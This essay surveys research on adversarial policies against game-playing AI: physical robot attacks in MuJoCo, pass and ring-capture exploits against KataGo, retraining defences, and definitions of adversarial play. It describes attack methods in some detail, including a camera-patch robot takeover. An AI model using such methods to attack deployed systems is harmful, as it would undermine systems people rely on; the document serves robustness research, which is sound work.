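Even with exact values, what counts as a mistake would depend on how the game is scored. If only the result counts, a player in a lost position cannot make a mistake, so Anderson and colleagues left those positions out of their data.

Suppose a win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and perfect play from the start of a chess game leads to a draw. An adversary gives away its queen, which turns a drawn position into a lost one, an error of 1. While its position remains lost, further bad moves add no error. If the victim later turns its won position into a lost one, an error of 2, the victim's payoff is 0 − 2 + 1 = −1. A victim that makes a single error of 1 against a strong opponent who makes no errors gets the same payoff. The adversary's total error is only 1 more than the strong opponent's, however badly it played while losing.

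This problem can be worse in Go, where the scoring usually rules out draws, so one side is theoretically lost before the first move. An adversary on that side could waste moves for most of the game, win because of one mistake by the victim, and still have a total error of 0.

Measuring the margin in points helps because it counts every wasted point. But it also penalises a program designed only to win for giving up a few points to make a won game safer, even though those moves may be perfect if only the result matters.

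### Errors that are good moves

The minimax value of a move assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, but an adversary with a copy of a frozen victim can find out what the victim will actually do. Suppose setting a trap would lose the adversary 2 points against perfect play, but this victim always responds with a 12-point error. The adversary then gains a net 10 points by setting the trap, so it may well be part of a best response. Measured by minimax value, it is still a 2-point error.

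Zare advises backgammon players to avoid a difficult position only if avoiding it is a smaller error than they would expect to make by playing it. Similarly, an adversary that is unsure how its victim will reply should set the trap if the victim falls into it more than one time in six, because 12 × 1/6 = 2.

In a related chess practice called *speculative play*, a player choosing between moves of equal minimax value picks the one that is harder for the opponent to answer. Anderson and colleagues suggest that choosing the easier one could count as a blunder in a looser sense. By that standard, an adversary that knew its victim and chose not to set the trap would be making a mistake.

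An adversary that errs by 25 points and still wins may be a weak player, or a capable one that has found where this victim goes wrong. One game isn't enough to tell which, because either kind of player might have made the same moves.

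## Checking how the victim is beaten: the simulated robot experiments

An experimenter can change something about either player and run a thousand more games. Gleave and colleagues did this with their simulated robots. They tried other strange opponents, hid the adversary from the victim, recorded the activity of the victim's neural network, compared different robot bodies and retrained the victim. Each check rules out some explanations of the adversary's wins and leaves others open.

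### The games and the victims

A team at OpenAI built the games in the physics simulator MuJoCo and published the players it had trained. Each player receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. Unless the adversary touches the victim or the ball, it can affect the victim only by changing its own joint positions, which the victim observes.

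| Game | Players | How the adversary wins | Victims attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | humanoid kicker (victim) and goalkeeper | the kicker doesn't score and the goalkeeper stays near the goal | 3 |
| You Shall Not Pass | humanoid runner (victim) and blocker | the runner doesn't reach the finish line | 1 |
| Sumo Humans | two humanoid wrestlers | it is still standing after the victim falls | 3 |
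| Sumo Ants | two four-legged wrestlers | the same | 4 |

The OpenAI team trained the victims in pairs for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps, with each player facing randomly chosen old versions of its partner. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as long. They trained five adversaries against each victim from different random starting points, kept the best one, and ran 1,000 games for each pairing.

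In You Shall Not Pass, the best adversary won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the runner's normal opponent, and it never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched, according to *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020). The goalkeeping adversary also stayed on the ground. In one pairing from Gleave and colleagues' slides, it won 93% of games, compared with 80% for a normal goalkeeper.

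Both games suit an adversary that can't do much, because the blocker and the goalkeeper win by default if the victim fails. Gleave told Filan that early attempts to attack from the kicker's side had worked less well, and that he hadn't retried them after improving the method. He suspected an adversarial kicker would be harder to train, since it would have to make the goalkeeper fail and then get up and score.

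In sumo, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the adversary can't win by lying down. It learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, it won less often than normal opponents did. Whether kneeling counts as adversarial depends on the definition, but a kneeling wrestler is presumably hard to topple, so some of these wins may simply come from good play.

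### How typical is 86%?

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the attack on the runner from eight random starting points. The adversaries' average win rate settled just above 50%, barely better than the normal blocker's 47%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference from the original result to the choice of starting points, but much of it could come from comparing their average with the original experiment's best of five runs.

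An attacker needs only one good adversary, so the best result is the right measure of how weak the victim is. The average better indicates how easy the weakness is to find, and it suggests that an attacker may need several runs.

Wu and colleagues also gave the adversary an extra reward for changing the victim's next action a lot while barely changing what the victim sees. This reward counts for more when the victim's action depends heavily on the adversary. The average win rate rose to about 60%, and the adversaries reached 50% after 11 million steps instead of 20 million. When Wu and colleagues chose the reward's weight at random, the average fell to about 40%. The extra reward therefore seems to help, provided its weight reflects how much the victim's action depends on the adversary.

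Weights & Biases' *Adversarial Policies in Multi-Agent Settings* describes a smaller rerun with the original code. The goalkeepers and blockers collapse in the same way, but there was only one run per game, and those runs may not have finished, so the results can't establish the win rate.

### Would any strange opponent win?

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would defeat the victims, which had trained only against opponents that stood up and fought. They tried one opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force at all. Both won less than 1% of their games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, but 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend.

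The most informative result comes from You Shall Not Pass, where the runner got past a humanoid that exerted no force and collapsed more than 99% of the time. So neither an unfamiliar sight nor a body on the ground is enough to stop this runner. Weights & Biases suggests that the runner trips because the blocker isn't making its usual side-to-side movement, but a limp blocker doesn't move from side to side either.

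The sumo result is much weaker evidence. A humanoid has to balance constantly, so one that moves at random or not at all will soon fall and lose under the rules, whether or not it confused its opponent.

In Kick and Defend, the kicker often failed even against a goalkeeper that wasn't trying to save shots. Unusual goalkeepers may disrupt its play, or it may just miss often. If a goalkeeper can win 30% to 50% of games by doing nothing, only about 40 to 60 percentage points of the adversary's 93% win rate need an explanation.

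These two opponents also cover only a small fraction of the ways a robot can behave strangely. Gleave told Filan that the OpenAI team had pushed one of the victims with random forces and it had coped well, which is some further evidence that the victims were fairly sturdy. But none of this shows whether the adversary wins by affecting what the victim sees.

### Hiding the adversary from the victim

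To find out, Gleave and colleagues blinded the victim to its opponent by replacing the numbers for the opponent's position with fixed values from a typical start of a game. They changed nothing else in the victim or the adversary. The blinded, or "masked", runner behaves as if its opponent were still standing where it began.

| | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
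| Runner is masked | 78% | 1% |

The mask lowers the runner's win rate by 31 points against the normal blocker, as one would expect, but raises it by 85 points against the adversary. If the adversary had been winning by getting in the way, the masked runner would still have bumped into it. Gleave and colleagues report a similar but less clear trend in the other games.

This also shows that the runner could have beaten this adversary, but it lost because of how it reacted. An ideal reasoner never expects to do worse with more information, because it can always ignore the extra information. The runner won 14% of its games with the information and 99% without it, so its regret against this adversary is at least 85 percentage points.

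Masking also distinguishes this adversary from a player who always plays paper, because blinding a rock-paper-scissors player without memory wouldn't make its opponent win less often. It doesn't distinguish the adversary from a skilled player who feints, such as a goalkeeper who leans left to draw the shot to the right. The goalkeeper is also exploiting what the kicker sees, and a kicker who didn't look might do better. But a good goalkeeper can still save some shots from a kicker who ignores the feint, while the adversary has no other skill to rely on and wins only 1% of its games once the runner stops reacting to it.

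The runners also can't be ranked by a single measure of skill, since the ordinary runner, which can see its opponent, does better against the normal blocker, while the masked runner does better against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues present this as a cycle in which the masked runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the ordinary runner, the ordinary runner beats the normal blocker, and the normal blocker beats the masked runner. The third link is weak, because the ordinary runner beats the normal blocker only about 53% of the time. But the lack of a single ranking doesn't depend on that link, because each runner does much better than the other against one of the two opponents.

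### Inside the victim's network

The mask shows that the runner's reaction to the adversary matters, but not what goes wrong inside the runner. Gleave and colleagues looked for clues in the victims' *activations*, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. They recorded 128 activations at each of 20,000 timesteps against each opponent.

They then fitted a *Gaussian mixture model* to the activations from games against one normal opponent. The model describes the data as 20 overlapping bell-shaped clusters and assigns a likelihood to any new set of activations. Activations from games against the adversary were the least likely. Those from games against the random opponent were only slightly more likely, although Gleave told Filan the gap was much larger. Activations from games against other normal opponents were almost as likely as held-out data from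 games against the original opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unlikely as those from games against the random opponent.

The adversary therefore puts the victim's network into an unusual state, but this can't fully explain why it wins, because the random blocker makes the network's state nearly as unusual and hardly ever wins. The likelihoods would be a poor way to detect adversaries in sumo, where an ordinary wrestler from a different training run looks as abnormal as a robot moving at random.

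Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The network's input includes the runner's own joints, so falling may itself cause unusual activations. Comparing activations only from before the runner loses its balance would help separate the two.

Gleave told Filan his best guess is that the victims learned cues that are useful but easy to exaggerate. For example, a kicker might learn to step one way when the goalkeeper's body faces the other. A goalkeeper that twists its limbs far beyond the normal range could then make the kicker take such a large step that it loses its balance. This would explain why random flailing doesn't work, since flailing seldom exaggerates the right cue enough. It would also explain the mask result, but no experiment has tested this guess directly.

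### Humanoids, ants and a message channel

If the adversary wins by finding a rare and harmful combination of joint positions, it should do better when it has more joints to work with. Gleave and colleagues tested this in sumo, where 24 numbers describe a humanoid's joint positions and 15 describe an ant's. The adversary won much less often as an ant than as a humanoid.

Ants and humanoids differ in more than their number of joints. Gleave pointed out to Filan that ants are also more stable, with four legs and a lower centre of mass. An ant stays up if it exerts roughly constant force, while a humanoid has to keep balancing. The ant victims may have withstood the attack because they are hard to knock over, even when their policies choose bad actions. Filan suggested matching an ant adversary with a humanoid victim, but the OpenAI team hadn't trained any players for that.

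Czempin and Gleave later added dimensions without changing either player's body. They used Simple Push, a small game with two landmarks, one of which is the real target. The defender knows which one is real, while the aggressor has to work it out by watching the defender. The standard attack failed in this game. Czempin and Gleave then let each player send one of 50 possible signals to the other at every step. The signals don't affect movement or rewards, and since the players are opponents, an optimal player would ignore them.

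With the signals, the attack worked. An adversary playing the defender earned almost twice as much as the defender from self-play. When Czempin and Gleave varied the number of signals, the attack succeeded with 50 or more and failed with fewer than 25. This is better evidence than the results with the ants, because balance plays no part. It still doesn't completely isolate the effect of the number of dimensions, because an adversary can send signals without limiting its other actions, while a robot that contorts its body can't use it for something else at the same time.

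The adversary did much worse as the aggressor, and needed about 20 million steps just to match the self-play aggressor. Czempin and Gleave think this is because the defender already has information about the target and less need to observe its opponent. This explanation fits the masked runner result, since a player that depends less on observing its opponent is harder to mislead.

However, victims can be vulnerable even when there are few dimensions. In Laser Tag, a simple game on a grid, adversaries overtook victims after an average of fewer than 15 million steps, though some victims resisted.

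### Retraining the victim

Gleave and colleagues also tried to repair the runner by training it for another 20 million timesteps. One version trained only against the adversary, and another faced the adversary in half its games and the normal blocker in the rest. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% (86% in some parts of the paper) to about 10% against both versions. So the runner could learn to beat the adversary while still seeing it.

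The version trained only against the adversary lost the ability to play against the normal blocker. The version with mixed training mostly kept it, and the normal blocker's win rate against it rose only from 48% to 57%. Wu and colleagues found the same problem with their stronger attack. Their retrained runner won more than 95% of its games against the adversary but only 16% on average against the normal blocker.

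Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had. In one pairing from their slides, the new adversary won 88% of games against the retrained runner and 76% against the original. It won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the old adversary had won without contact.

Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining protected the runner from being confused and forced the attacker to interfere physically. That seems reasonable, but it rests on one game. The new adversary also succeeds against the original runner, which suggests that the new weakness existed before retraining and the first attack didn't find it.

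Training against a larger variety of opponents might fix more weaknesses at once. Czempin and Gleave tested this by training one agent against a population of opponents. In Simple Push, training against two opponents was enough to make an adversary with the same amount of training do no better than a normal opponent, and using 16 gave little further benefit. In Laser Tag, a population of 80 nearly doubled the number of steps an adversary needed, but took about 80 times as much computing power. Adversaries that kept training still won on average.

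### Counting contacts

If some adversaries win by tripping the runner and others by confusing it, counting how often the robots touch is one simple way to tell them apart. An internship project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, did this in You Shall Not Pass. The results appeared only in an unreviewed draft, so they deserve less weight than the published experiments.

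The project trained runners and blockers in increasingly long turns, freezing one side while the other learned. It then played the resulting policies against each other and recorded wins and contacts. One group of blockers won by knocking the runner over, so their win rate depended on the number of contacts. Another group won without any contact, and the draft uses the term "adversarial policies in a proper sense" only for these. The new behaviours included doing the splits, sitting and jumping, and knocking the runner down with a hand.

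The draft also treats the results as a graph, with an arrow from each winner to each loser, and finds cycles in it. The weakest arrow in the reported cycle is a win rate of about 54%, so the evidence for a complete cycle is modest. One training set-up produced weak runners and blockers, and the analysis excludes it.

Contacts are easy to count in a simulator, but they can be a misleading sign of how the blocker won. A blocker might win by standing in the way and forcing a long detour, without touching or confusing the runner. A confused runner might stumble into the blocker, which would look like a physical win. Masking the runner would distinguish these cases better, because the runner could no longer react to the blocker but would still have to get past it.

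### Later attacks on robots and teams

Gleave's slides list some limits of the original experiments. They used one family of games, all the victims came from self-play, and the adversary's movements affected the victim's input in a simple way. Researchers still use these games; *PolicyGuard* (2026), for example, tests a defence against planted faults in You Shall Not Pass, sumo and two related races. Some of its victims automatically switch to a policy that fails when the opponent makes a particular movement. Such a victim would be a good test of the checks above, because the experimenter already knows why it loses.

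*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the attack to environments with several parties, where the attacker controls neutral agents instead of the victim's opponent. Retraining the victim worked even less well than it had for the runner. When victims trained against three adversarial agents, their learning didn't converge, and they got worse at their ordinary task.

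Other recent attacks on robots alter the victim's input directly. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), a human operator steers a robot by inserting prepared image patches into its camera stream. The attack works in simulation and on physical robots, but it needs access to the robot's network and video feed. With that access, an attacker can steer the robot's reactions quite precisely.

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) covers defences for teams of physical robots in which a hostile member may block paths or cause collisions. Masking the other robots from the victim's view wouldn't protect it from that, because a robot the victim can't see can still block its path.

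## Checking whether the winner is a strong player: the Go experiments

The robots that beat the simulated runner have hardly been tested against other opponents. In Go, an attacker's policy can play against independent programs and humans of every level. KataGo, the program that Wang and colleagues attacked, plays far better than any human when it searches. If a policy beats KataGo and then loses to a novice, it can't have won by being good at Go in general.

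### A cycle and a budget

A high win rate alone doesn't show that the winner is an attacker, because a version of KataGo that trained for longer or searched more deeply could also beat the original. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured the computing power that the adversary used in training and in choosing its moves.

That excludes brute force, but the adversary could still be a better player that took little compute to train. To rule this out, the experiments use the three-player cycle from the rock-paper-scissors example, in which some baseline player must lose to KataGo and beat the adversary.

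| Winner | Cheaper than the victim? | Loses to players the victim beats? |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained for longer | no | no |
| a stronger program from a more efficient method | yes | no |
| Wang and colleagues' adversaries | yes | yes |

A policy that beat KataGo but lost to novices would be exploiting a specific weakness even if it had taken more compute to train than KataGo. The cycle, in which the policy beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and novices beat the policy, is therefore a better guide than training compute to whether the win came from general strength or from exploiting a weakness. The compute mostly measures how hard the weakness was to find.

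The KataGo network in these experiments took at least 15,881 GPU-days to train, where a GPU-day is one day on a single V100 graphics processor. Without search it plays like a weak professional, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move.

### Winning by passing

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19. A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a *liberty*. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the computer rules used here, each player then scores their stones plus the empty areas that only their stones border.

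The first adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was much stronger. KataGo could have captured those stones, but until it did, they stopped the areas around them from counting as its territory. It passed anyway. The adversary passed in reply, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. (Whether such a win should count is a separate dispute about scoring.)

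This pass attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search and took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points, but one more pass would end the game with KataGo losing by about 86 points.

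To check whether passing caused KataGo's losses, Wang and colleagues stopped it from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games, so a single change to the victim removed its wins, as with masking the runner. The change hardly affected KataGo's strength, and the defended version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search.

Part of the pass attack requires no trained adversary, no skill and no knowledge of the victim. Wang and colleagues tried some simple players, including one that made random moves around the edge of the board. Playing White, this edge player won 45% of games against the undefended KataGo without search. An earlier KataGo network lost every game to the edge player and to a player that chose any legal move at random.

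The simple players won mostly as White, because White gets bonus points for moving second, while the trained adversary won with either colour and often by more than 50 points. The simple attacks worked poorly once KataGo used four visits of search, and the trained adversary couldn't exploit it when it used 32 or more.

### Winning with a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the defended KataGo. In a typical game, the attack went like this:

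1. By move 20, the adversary had started a small square of stones that looked certain to die.
2. KataGo surrounded the square, and its own stones formed a closed ring.
3. From about move 74, the adversary gradually surrounded the ring from outside.
4. KataGo could have saved the ring with one simple move at any time before move 189. It didn't, and the adversary eventually captured the whole ring.

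An expert on the team thought that someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the saving move. The expert also thought the adversary played poorly from the start. KataGo's estimate of its own chances of winning passed 90% before move 10, and a strong human would have had a large advantage in the same position.

This *cyclic attack* (named after the shape of the ring, not the cycle of three players) took 2,223 GPU-days to train, 14% of the compute used to train the victim. An earlier version reached a 94% win rate at 4,096 visits with 7.6% of the victim's training compute. Much of the compute went to running the victim's searches. The adversary's training used less than 2% as many games as KataGo's.

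| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with the passing defence | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo with the passing defence | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| original KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| original KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the true win rate in the last row could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. But a victim at that setting takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so deeper search is not a practical defence.

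More search helps KataGo up to a point. The expert picked ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. The adversary also seems to have adapted to deeper search. In games against a victim with ten million visits, the capture came about 8.4 moves after the victim's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 for an earlier adversary against a victim that searched less.

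KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. By then the ring had long been impossible to save. KataGo had a blind spot like that of the evaluator in the invented example of the 40-point gain. An analyst who relied on KataGo's estimates would place the mistake far too late.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network passes information from stone to neighbouring stone and can't detect when that information has gone all the way round a ring. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues didn't test this mechanism directly, but they showed that the ring affects KataGo's evaluations. They broke the ring in a position from a real game by changing the colour of one stone. This moved the score by at most a point and didn't change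 the best moves or the safety of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

This is much like the panda photograph, since a change that shouldn't affect the answer does, but here an ordinary opponent can create the misleading position through legal play.

### Novices who beat the adversary

The adversaries beat KataGo, and KataGo is already known to beat amateurs. To complete the cycle, Wang and colleagues had to show that amateurs beat the adversaries. A novice on the team played two games against each adversary and won all four, beating the cyclic one by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

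The comparison with humans isn't entirely fair to the adversaries, because they plan by predicting the opponent's replies, and in these games they predicted that a human would play like KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a more accurate model of human play would have helped much, but they didn't test one.

Programs alone can also form a cycle. As the pass adversary continued to train, its win rate against an earlier KataGo network fell to about 22%, while it was winning nearly every game against the latest one. The earlier network can serve as the baseline player because it is weaker than the latest network.

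A baseline player can withstand the attack by accident. One very early KataGo network became harder to beat as the cyclic adversary improved against later networks. The team's expert attributed this to the early network's habit of making needless defensive moves when far ahead, as beginners do. Some of those moves happened to save the group that the adversary was trying to capture.

As with the poker best responses, the winner's losses to weak players show only that it is specialised. The Go result is more striking because the victim is so much stronger than the baseline.

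### A weakness that people can learn

The cyclic adversary trained only against KataGo, and its search models KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues tested it against two other superhuman programs without retraining. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the trap himself, without computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on the public server. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and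 Sai.

The trained policy is a good example of exploiting one fixed opponent, because it wins 97% of games against KataGo and only a few percent against the other programs. Many of those programs share the weakness it exploits, though. A program drawn at random from a fixed list is still a fixed opponent, so an attacker could treat the whole family of programs as the victim and look for the policy with the highest average win rate against the list. Pelrine's version of the attack is probably closer to that policy than the trained adversary is.

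Pelrine's wins are harder to fit to the three-player test because he is a strong player who would beat the novices who beat the adversary. A cycle with him and KataGo would need a stronger baseline, such as a top professional. If the best player in the world learned the same trick, there might be no stronger player to serve as the baseline, although the winning moves would be the same. The test's result therefore depends on how well the winner plays in general as well as on how they beat KataGo.

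### What a ranking leaves unexplained

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* gives a more precise way to think about this. Let φ(v, w) be how well player *v* does against player *w*, measured as *v*'s win rate minus one half. The paper proves that any such game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part:

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) defines the rating f(v) as *v*'s average result against the whole population, and c(v, w) as the part of *v*'s result against *w* that the difference in their ratings doesn't explain. For each player, c averages to zero, so a player that does better than the ratings predict against one opponent must do worse than they predict against others.

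If c were zero everywhere, an attacker training against a fixed victim *w* would maximise f(v) − f(w). Since f(w) is constant, the best attacker would be the player with the highest rating, whoever the victim was. A best response to KataGo would also be a best response to a novice. Choosing a policy for one particular victim can therefore help only if c isn't zero.

*Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) applies the same split to a finite table of results. For example, a population might consist of KataGo, the cyclic adversary and ten equally strong amateurs, where the adversary beats KataGo 97% of the time, KataGo always beats the amateurs, and the amateurs always beat the adversary. KataGo's rating is then (10 × 0.5 − 0.47) / 12 ≈ 0.38, the adversary's is −0.38, and each amateur's is 0.

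| Game | Result | Explained by ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversary against KataGo | +0.47 | −0.76 | +1.23 |
| KataGo against an amateur | +0.50 | +0.38 | +0.12 |
| an amateur against the adversary | +0.50 | +0.38 | +0.12 |

The ratings explain most of the amateurs' results, but they give the wrong favourite when the adversary plays KataGo, and this reversal is the evidence of a cycle. A gap between actual and predicted win rates proves little, even in the direction a cycle would produce, because a win rate can't exceed 100% however strong the favourite is, and even a perfectly ranked population would show small gaps.

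The split also depends on which players are in the population. With only one amateur, the three ratings are almost equal and all three games have a leftover of 0.49, so the results look like rock-paper-scissors. With no amateurs, the adversary would look like the better player. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* warns that a player that seems outclassed may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has seen. Failing to find a baseline that beats the adversary is therefore weak evidence that the adversary is strong.

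### Cycles among strong players

If cycles existed only among weak players, they would pose little threat to a program as good as KataGo. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proposes something close to this. It compares a game to a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of cycles at that level. The spinning top is wide in the middle, where many styles beat one another in circles, and narrows towards perfect play, where skill decides nearly every result.

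The paper also proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> policies. The proof relies on Go games being long enough for each player to signal at least 1,000 bits of information, by playing on one half of the board, before the result is settled. Contrived policies can use these signals to identify each other and then win or lose according to any prearranged list of results. No one would seriously play this way, and according to the paper, such policies probably sit in the wide middle of the spinning top.

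Wang and colleagues argue that, on this view, games involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, yet they found a large cycle. The conflict is clearer in the paper's simplified model, which sorts policies into layers so that every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one. If the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a novice, and the novice beats the adversary, all three must be in the same layer.

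This means that superhuman strength doesn't guarantee that an agent is in the narrow part of the top. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, which concerns what happens near perfect play, because KataGo may be further from perfect play than its results against humans suggest. The paper had warned that a learning algorithm trained to beat a given agent might find a very weak policy that does so, and it cited earlier cases from the computer games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

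### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 400 games against a new KataGo network with search, and 5.9% of games against the same network without search.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, though the second figure comes from only 40 games. It still won by capturing a ring, but it now built the ring along one side of the board instead of in a corner. Adapting to the new victim also made it weaker against the original KataGo, against which its win rate fell from 97% to 56%.

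The retraining did increase the compute needed for the attack. Wang and colleagues roughly extrapolated that reaching a 90% win rate against the new network would take around 10,000 GPU-days, nearly two thirds of what the original KataGo took to train. If the definition of an attack required it to use little compute, the same trick could stop being an attack merely because the victim had improved.

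Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, instead consider a victim program more robust if an attacker needs more computing power to defeat it, and if the program can overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching more. They add a human standard, under which nobody should be able to make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a human wouldn't.

KataGo still fell short by these measures. A new cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from that attack to KataGo's training, but another adversary, which built a larger and longer ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

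Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring of stones. Training it took 6% as much compute as training the victim. In this *gift attack*, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to recapture one. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, but it won less often against deeper search.

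### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Since KataGo could learn to resist any particular adversary, Tseng and colleagues tried training it against new attacks until none worked. They trained a victim against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved victim, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself.

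The results among these players come close to a ranking, with few cycles. At 16 visits, each adversary usually beat the victim it had trained against, the next victim beat that adversary, and later players on both sides generally beat earlier ones. A researcher who tested the last adversary only against the earlier victims would find that none of them beat it, and might mistake it for a strong Go player.

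The victim here also trains partly against a frozen opponent and learns to beat it, as an attacker does. But the retrained victim keeps most of its general strength, while the adversaries still win with rings of stones that humans can easily handle. Comparing both with outside players would tell them apart, despite their similar training.

The final victim was still vulnerable. The last adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A fresh adversary, which had never played against the intermediate victims, also learned to capture rings. Trained with less than 5% of the victim's training compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

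Tseng and colleagues then tested whether the design of KataGo's network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups by a local rule that fails on larger ones. Tseng's team trained a new program only on games it played against itself, using a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that the program reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

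At 65,536 visits, the new program lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic adversary. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may explore little.

In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so a way to find attacks with less computing power would help the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one possible way, a method called MADRID that needs no trained opponent to search for situations in which an agent fails. But as with Lan and colleagues' extra stones, an opponent might not be able to bring about a situation that defeats a program.

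## Definitions of adversarial play tested on disputed cases

Nearly any definition of an attack covers the Go adversary that captures rings of stones, because it trained against one victim, took less compute to train than the victim did, and loses to novices. Choosing between definitions requires cases where they disagree.

### Seven definitions

In this table, to "beat" a victim means to earn more than the value of the game against it.

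| Definition | A policy is adversarial if |
|---|---|
| best response | no other policy earns more against the frozen victim |
| intent | somebody chose it to make this particular victim do badly |
| cost | it beats the victim and took far less computing power to train than the victim did |
| cycle | it beats the victim, the victim beats some third player, and the third player beats it |
| observation | it beats the victim, but stops doing so once the victim can't see what it is doing |
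| error | it beats the victim although its own moves gave away a lot against perfect play |
| regret | no other policy leaves the victim further short of the best result it could have had |

Under the best-response definition, adversarial play is the same as optimal play against a fixed opponent. The other six definitions don't require a best response, so an adversary could meet them without winning as often as possible. Nobody trained any of the policies below to maximise regret, so they meet the regret definition only if they happen to maximise it.

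### Seven cases

- A cheaper but stronger Go program. Suppose it trains by self-play on a tenth of KataGo's computing power, then wins every game against KataGo and against everyone KataGo beats.
- The pass attack on KataGo without search.
- The kneeling sumo wrestler, against the victim that usually fell over while trying to tackle it.
- The tripping blocker, which lies on the ground until the retrained runner falls over it.
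- A trick opening in human Go. Filan told Gleave that, as an amateur, he is vulnerable to moves that resemble a standard opening but need a very different reply. He answers out of habit and ends up a couple of points behind.
- A poker player who notices that an opponent folds too often when raised, and so raises somewhat more often than an equilibrium player would.
- The weak opponent of Gleave's constructed victim. The victim is an optimal policy with a classifier added. If the classifier recognises this one opponent, the victim resigns.

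| Case | Best response | Intent | Cost | Cycle | Observation | Error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheaper, stronger program | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | possibly |
| pass attack | almost | yes | yes | yes | unclear | yes | almost |
| kneeling wrestler | unknown | yes | yes | unknown | partly | undefined | unknown |
| tripping blocker | unknown | yes | yes | unknown | probably not | undefined | unknown |
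| trick opening | no | yes | unclear | usually not | unclear | no | no |
| poker player | no | yes | unclear | usually not | yes | undefined | no |
| constructed victim's opponent | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | not necessarily | yes |

No two columns agree on every case, and no case gets a clear "yes" in all seven.

Anyone who wants to win a zero-sum game also wants the opponent to lose, so a definition based on intent has to require aiming at one particular victim. Under that definition, the cheaper program's play isn't adversarial, because the program never met KataGo in training. The poker player and the trick opening do count as adversarial, although most people would call both ordinary competition. The constructed victim's opponent doesn't count, because it plays the way it always plays. The same moves would count if an attacker learned about the classifier and copied them.

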